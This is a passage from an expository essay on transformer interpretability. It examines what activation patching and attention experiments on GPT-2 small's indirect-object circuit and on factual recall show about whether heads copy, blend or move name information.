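The 2022 paper patched the outputs of heads but did not map the residual stream by layer and position. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used TransformerLens library, does this for eight prompts. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in which name they repeat, such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave". The average logit difference in favour of the right name is 3.55. When the model gets the other prompt in each pair, the difference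 in favour of the original answer is therefore −3.55. The tutorial patches residual streams from runs on the original prompts into runs on the other prompts, and scores each patch from 0 (no change) to 1 (the original answer fully restored).

At first, the whole effect is at the repeated name. In layers 7 and 8, the effect shifts to the final "to", and the tutorial says the information "is moved to the final token". The S-inhibition heads are in these layers, so the map agrees well with the circuit.

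But the map doesn't trace the answer. The two prompts in a pair are identical up to the repeated name, including "John and Mary", so the causal mask ensures that their streams at those positions are identical at every layer. Patching the first "Mary" therefore replaces a vector with itself, and the map shows no effect there in any layer, even though the name mover heads have to read the answer from that position.

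The signal that jumps in layers 7 and 8 indicates which name to avoid. At the start of layer 9, the stream at "to" already determines the answer, but the name mover heads haven't yet copied the name into it. The tutorial's measurements support this. It converts the stream at "to" directly into logits after each layer. By this measure, the model can't do the task at all before layer 7, and nearly all of its performance comes from the attention heads in layer 9. In the lookback experiments, the reference to a drink likewise arrived many layers before the drink itself.

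Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter this sentence, each tracing something different. Replacing a name with a new one traces where the model represents the name. Changing the positions of the two names, but not their roles, traces the name of the indirect object but not its position. To trace Mary, we could replace her first mention with "Anne". Based on the circuit, we would expect the effect to stay at that position until layer 9 and shift to the word "to" over the next few layers, because several heads in layers 9 to 11 read the name.

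### Whether name mover heads copy, move or blend

Wang and colleagues made three measurements that bear on what the name mover heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) do with the name they read.

- **Attention.** On average, the heads give the correct name an attention weight of 0.59.
- **Copying score.** The researchers took the stream at a name after the first layer, multiplied it by a head's OV map, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
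- **Attention and logit.** Across 500 examples, the more weight a head gave to a name, the more strongly its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81.

The copying score shows that the OV maps preserve a name's identity, so these heads copy in the narrow sense as well as the broad one. But the score simulates a head that gives the name all its attention, and on average the heads give it less. The score also uses the residual stream after the first layer, whereas the heads read it eight or nine layers later. The correlation partly makes up for these limits because it comes from ordinary runs of the whole model.

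When a name mover head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.59, what it writes depends on where the other 0.41 goes. If the rest goes to a first token whose value vector is close to zero, the head writes a copy of Mary at 59% strength. If it all goes to "John", the head writes a blend, and if the two names have equally long vectors at right angles, Mary's component is larger by only 0.18 of that length. The S-inhibition heads reduce this blending. When the researchers disrupted these heads' effect on the name mover heads' queries, the weight on the first "John" rose. The 0.59 is an average, so it could also come from a head that attends almost entirely to Mary in some sentences and hardly at all in others.

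The weighted sum predicts the correlation. These heads write a name more strongly or more weakly, rather than simply selecting one and sending it on whole.

They don't move the name in the literal sense. The causal mask already rules that out, and the circuit also contains good evidence that the name survives the first reads. L9H6 and L9H9 read it in layer 9. L10H0 reads it in layer 10, attends to the same position and still writes "Mary". If the layer 9 heads had taken the name away, L10H0 would have found nothing there. L10H7 and L11H10, which also attend to the name but lower its logit, must find it there too. (L10H7 is the head that later work identified as a copy suppression head.)

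The stream at "to" therefore receives several copies of one name, some positive and some negative. In the tutorial's measurements, the negative copies outweigh the positive ones in layers 10 and 11, and the model's preference for the correct name shrinks after layer 9.

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they call *backup name mover heads*, took over. Before the name mover heads were disabled, four of the eight backup heads already attended to names and wrote them in much the same way, but with less effect. Two more attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and wrote both, which is a blend by any definition.

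The 26 heads together reach 87% of the full model's logit difference, but the researchers found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit is missing some of the mechanism. It is also uncertain how far these findings extend to other models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the researchers again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the logits, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

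### A small model that solves the task by blending

The TransformerLens tutorial considers two ways to solve the task. A model could copy both names to the final position and delete the repeated one, or it could use the repetition to steer attention towards the other name. GPT-2 small mostly uses the second method. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) found that a much smaller model learns something closer to the first.

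Adhikari trained models with no MLPs or normalisation on a simplified version of the task. Each text has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker where the model must output the other name. There are six names, which makes 60 possible texts. The residual stream has eight numbers per position.

A model with a single head fails to pick the correct name. It attends about equally to the two names, copies both and gives each a probability of about 0.5. A model with two heads in the same layer and no more parameters gets every text right. One head's output points mostly along the sum of the two names' vectors, and the other's mostly along the correct name's vector minus the wrong one's.

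In an idealized version, Mary is (1, 0) and John is (0, 1). The first head writes (0.5, 0.5) and the second writes (0.5, −0.5). These add up to (1, 0), a copy of Mary, even though neither output is a copy by itself. Attention weights can't be negative, so the minus sign must come from the OV map. The trained heads are less tidy, and the second one also writes some of the sum of the two names and some of the correct name alone.

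This model relies on fixed positions. When Adhikari trained the same architecture without position vectors, both heads attended mostly to the correct name, which made them more like name mover heads, but accuracy fell to about 70%. The comparison shows that a model can deliver a single clean name without any head that selects it, so someone looking for a name mover head could miss the mechanism. It doesn't show that GPT-2 uses sums and differences, since GPT-2 has to handle ordinary text and far more names.

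### Factual recall

Patching maps of factual recall must show the same kind of jump. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing* to study how a model completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in". The method adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Colosseum"), which usually makes the correct answer much less likely. It then restores one internal vector at a time from the run without noise and measures how much of the answer's probability recovers.

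The noise enters at the subject, so only the subject's streams differ at first. At the end, the model predicts the next word from the last token's stream alone. So if restoring vectors brings the answer back, the effect must start at the subject and finish at the last token. The effect's disappearance at the subject doesn't show whether the subject's streams still encode the Colosseum or its city.

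Causal tracing also depends on how much noise the researchers add. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than in the original study, a model can recover the right answer. They prefer to use a second prompt that names a different landmark but keeps the language, sentence structure and kind of question the same.

In 2023, Geva and colleagues studied factual recall with *attention knockout*, which stops one position from reading another in chosen layers. This tests the read, not what either position holds. If the last token reads the subject only in certain layers, blocking the read in other layers should have little effect. The last token's dependence on the subject then appears to end after those layers, although the block does not change what the subject position holds.

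### Tests that separate presence from use

Three experiments could distinguish a copy from a literal move and from a case where the source loses its content for unrelated reasons. All three test the source after the layer where a head normally reads it.

| Experiment | Copy | Literal move | Unrelated overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the source | Content found | Content gone | Content gone |
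| Patch the source and watch a second, later reader | Its output changes | No change | No change |
| Block the first read, then probe the source | Content found | Content found | Content gone |

A probe tests whether information is present, so it can find information that no head uses. It can also miss information that has changed form, as in token erasure.

The second experiment tests presence and use together, and is convenient to run in GPT-2 small. In the sentence about Mary, one could replace the stream after layer 9 at the first mention of her name with the version for "Anne", and let only L10H0 read the replacement. If L10H0 then wrote "Anne", the position would still have held a readable name after the layer 9 heads had read it. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since the name might have survived in a form that L10H0 can't read.

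Blocking a read tests whether that read caused the source to lose its content. In a left-to-right model, the causal mask already guarantees that a later position's read did not cause the loss. In a bidirectional model, it could have. Of the three experiments, only this one can distinguish a literal move from a copy that happened to coincide with the loss.

When an experimenter blocks a source by setting its score to minus infinity, softmax shares that source's weight among the others. With weights of 0.7 for Alice, 0.2 for Bob and 0.1 for "to", blocking Alice raises Bob to 0.67 and "to" to 0.33. The head stops writing Alice's information, but it also writes more than three times as much of Bob's, and either change could alter the model's answer. Setting Alice's weight to 0 and leaving the others unchanged avoids this, although the weights then sum to only 0.3.

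Blocks can also separate what a source contributes to selection from what it contributes to content. In a model with two layers of one head each, Adhikari removed the first layer's output from what the second head uses to compute its queries, keys or values, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. So the second head used the first layer's output both to decide where to look and as part of what it copied. (The paper's abstract credits mainly queries and keys, which doesn't match these figures.)

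The clearest recent measurements of presence and use come from a different setting. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to information a model has learned but later training doesn't reward. They trained four-layer transformers to predict sequences produced by two hidden variables, then fine-tuned them to make decisions that depend on only one. They measured the presence of the other variable with linear probes, and its use by swapping pairs of histories that differed only in that variable and checking whether the decision changed.

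After supervised fine-tuning, the part of this information that helps to predict the next token was 98% as recoverable by a probe as before. The decision's response to the ignored variable had fallen to 15% of its original size, but the same network's next-token predictions still responded to it. A patching map based only on the decision would therefore have shown little effect.

These results compare a network before and after fine-tuning, not one position before and after a read, and most come from small models on artificial data. They still show that content can lose almost all its effect while remaining nearly intact, as the toy example predicts for a source after it has been read for the last time.

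### The case for saying "moving"

The word does describe a real movement, in the place where an intervention works. In the toy example, an experimenter who wants to change the answer must intervene at "Alice" before layer 3 and at "to" afterwards, even though the content is at both places after layer 3. This change is often the main thing researchers want to know when they trace a circuit, and "the information moves to the last token in layers 7 and 8" is a short way to describe it.

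Researchers who use the word "move" also explain what they mean by it, and readers of their definitions would not expect the source to be left empty. Wang and colleagues write in a caption that heads "move information between residual streams", then explain which streams a head reads from and which it writes to. They also describe the name mover heads as copying the names they attend to. Dutta and colleagues use both words for the same heads, saying in one passage that they "move information" between related entities and in another that they copy it from one entity to the other.

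The TransformerLens tutorial uses the word "move" to correct a different mistake. It explains that a head that attends to a full stop may not be using information about punctuation. The head moves information from the residual stream at that position, which may by then hold a summary of the whole sentence.

The word "mover" can lead people to conclusions that the definition doesn't support, such as the claim that information was "encoded elsewhere" because a patch had no effect. To remove Mary's name from GPT-2 small's internal state after layer 9, someone would have to edit the residual stream at both "to" and "Mary", because L10H0 reads the name from the "Mary" position in the next layer.
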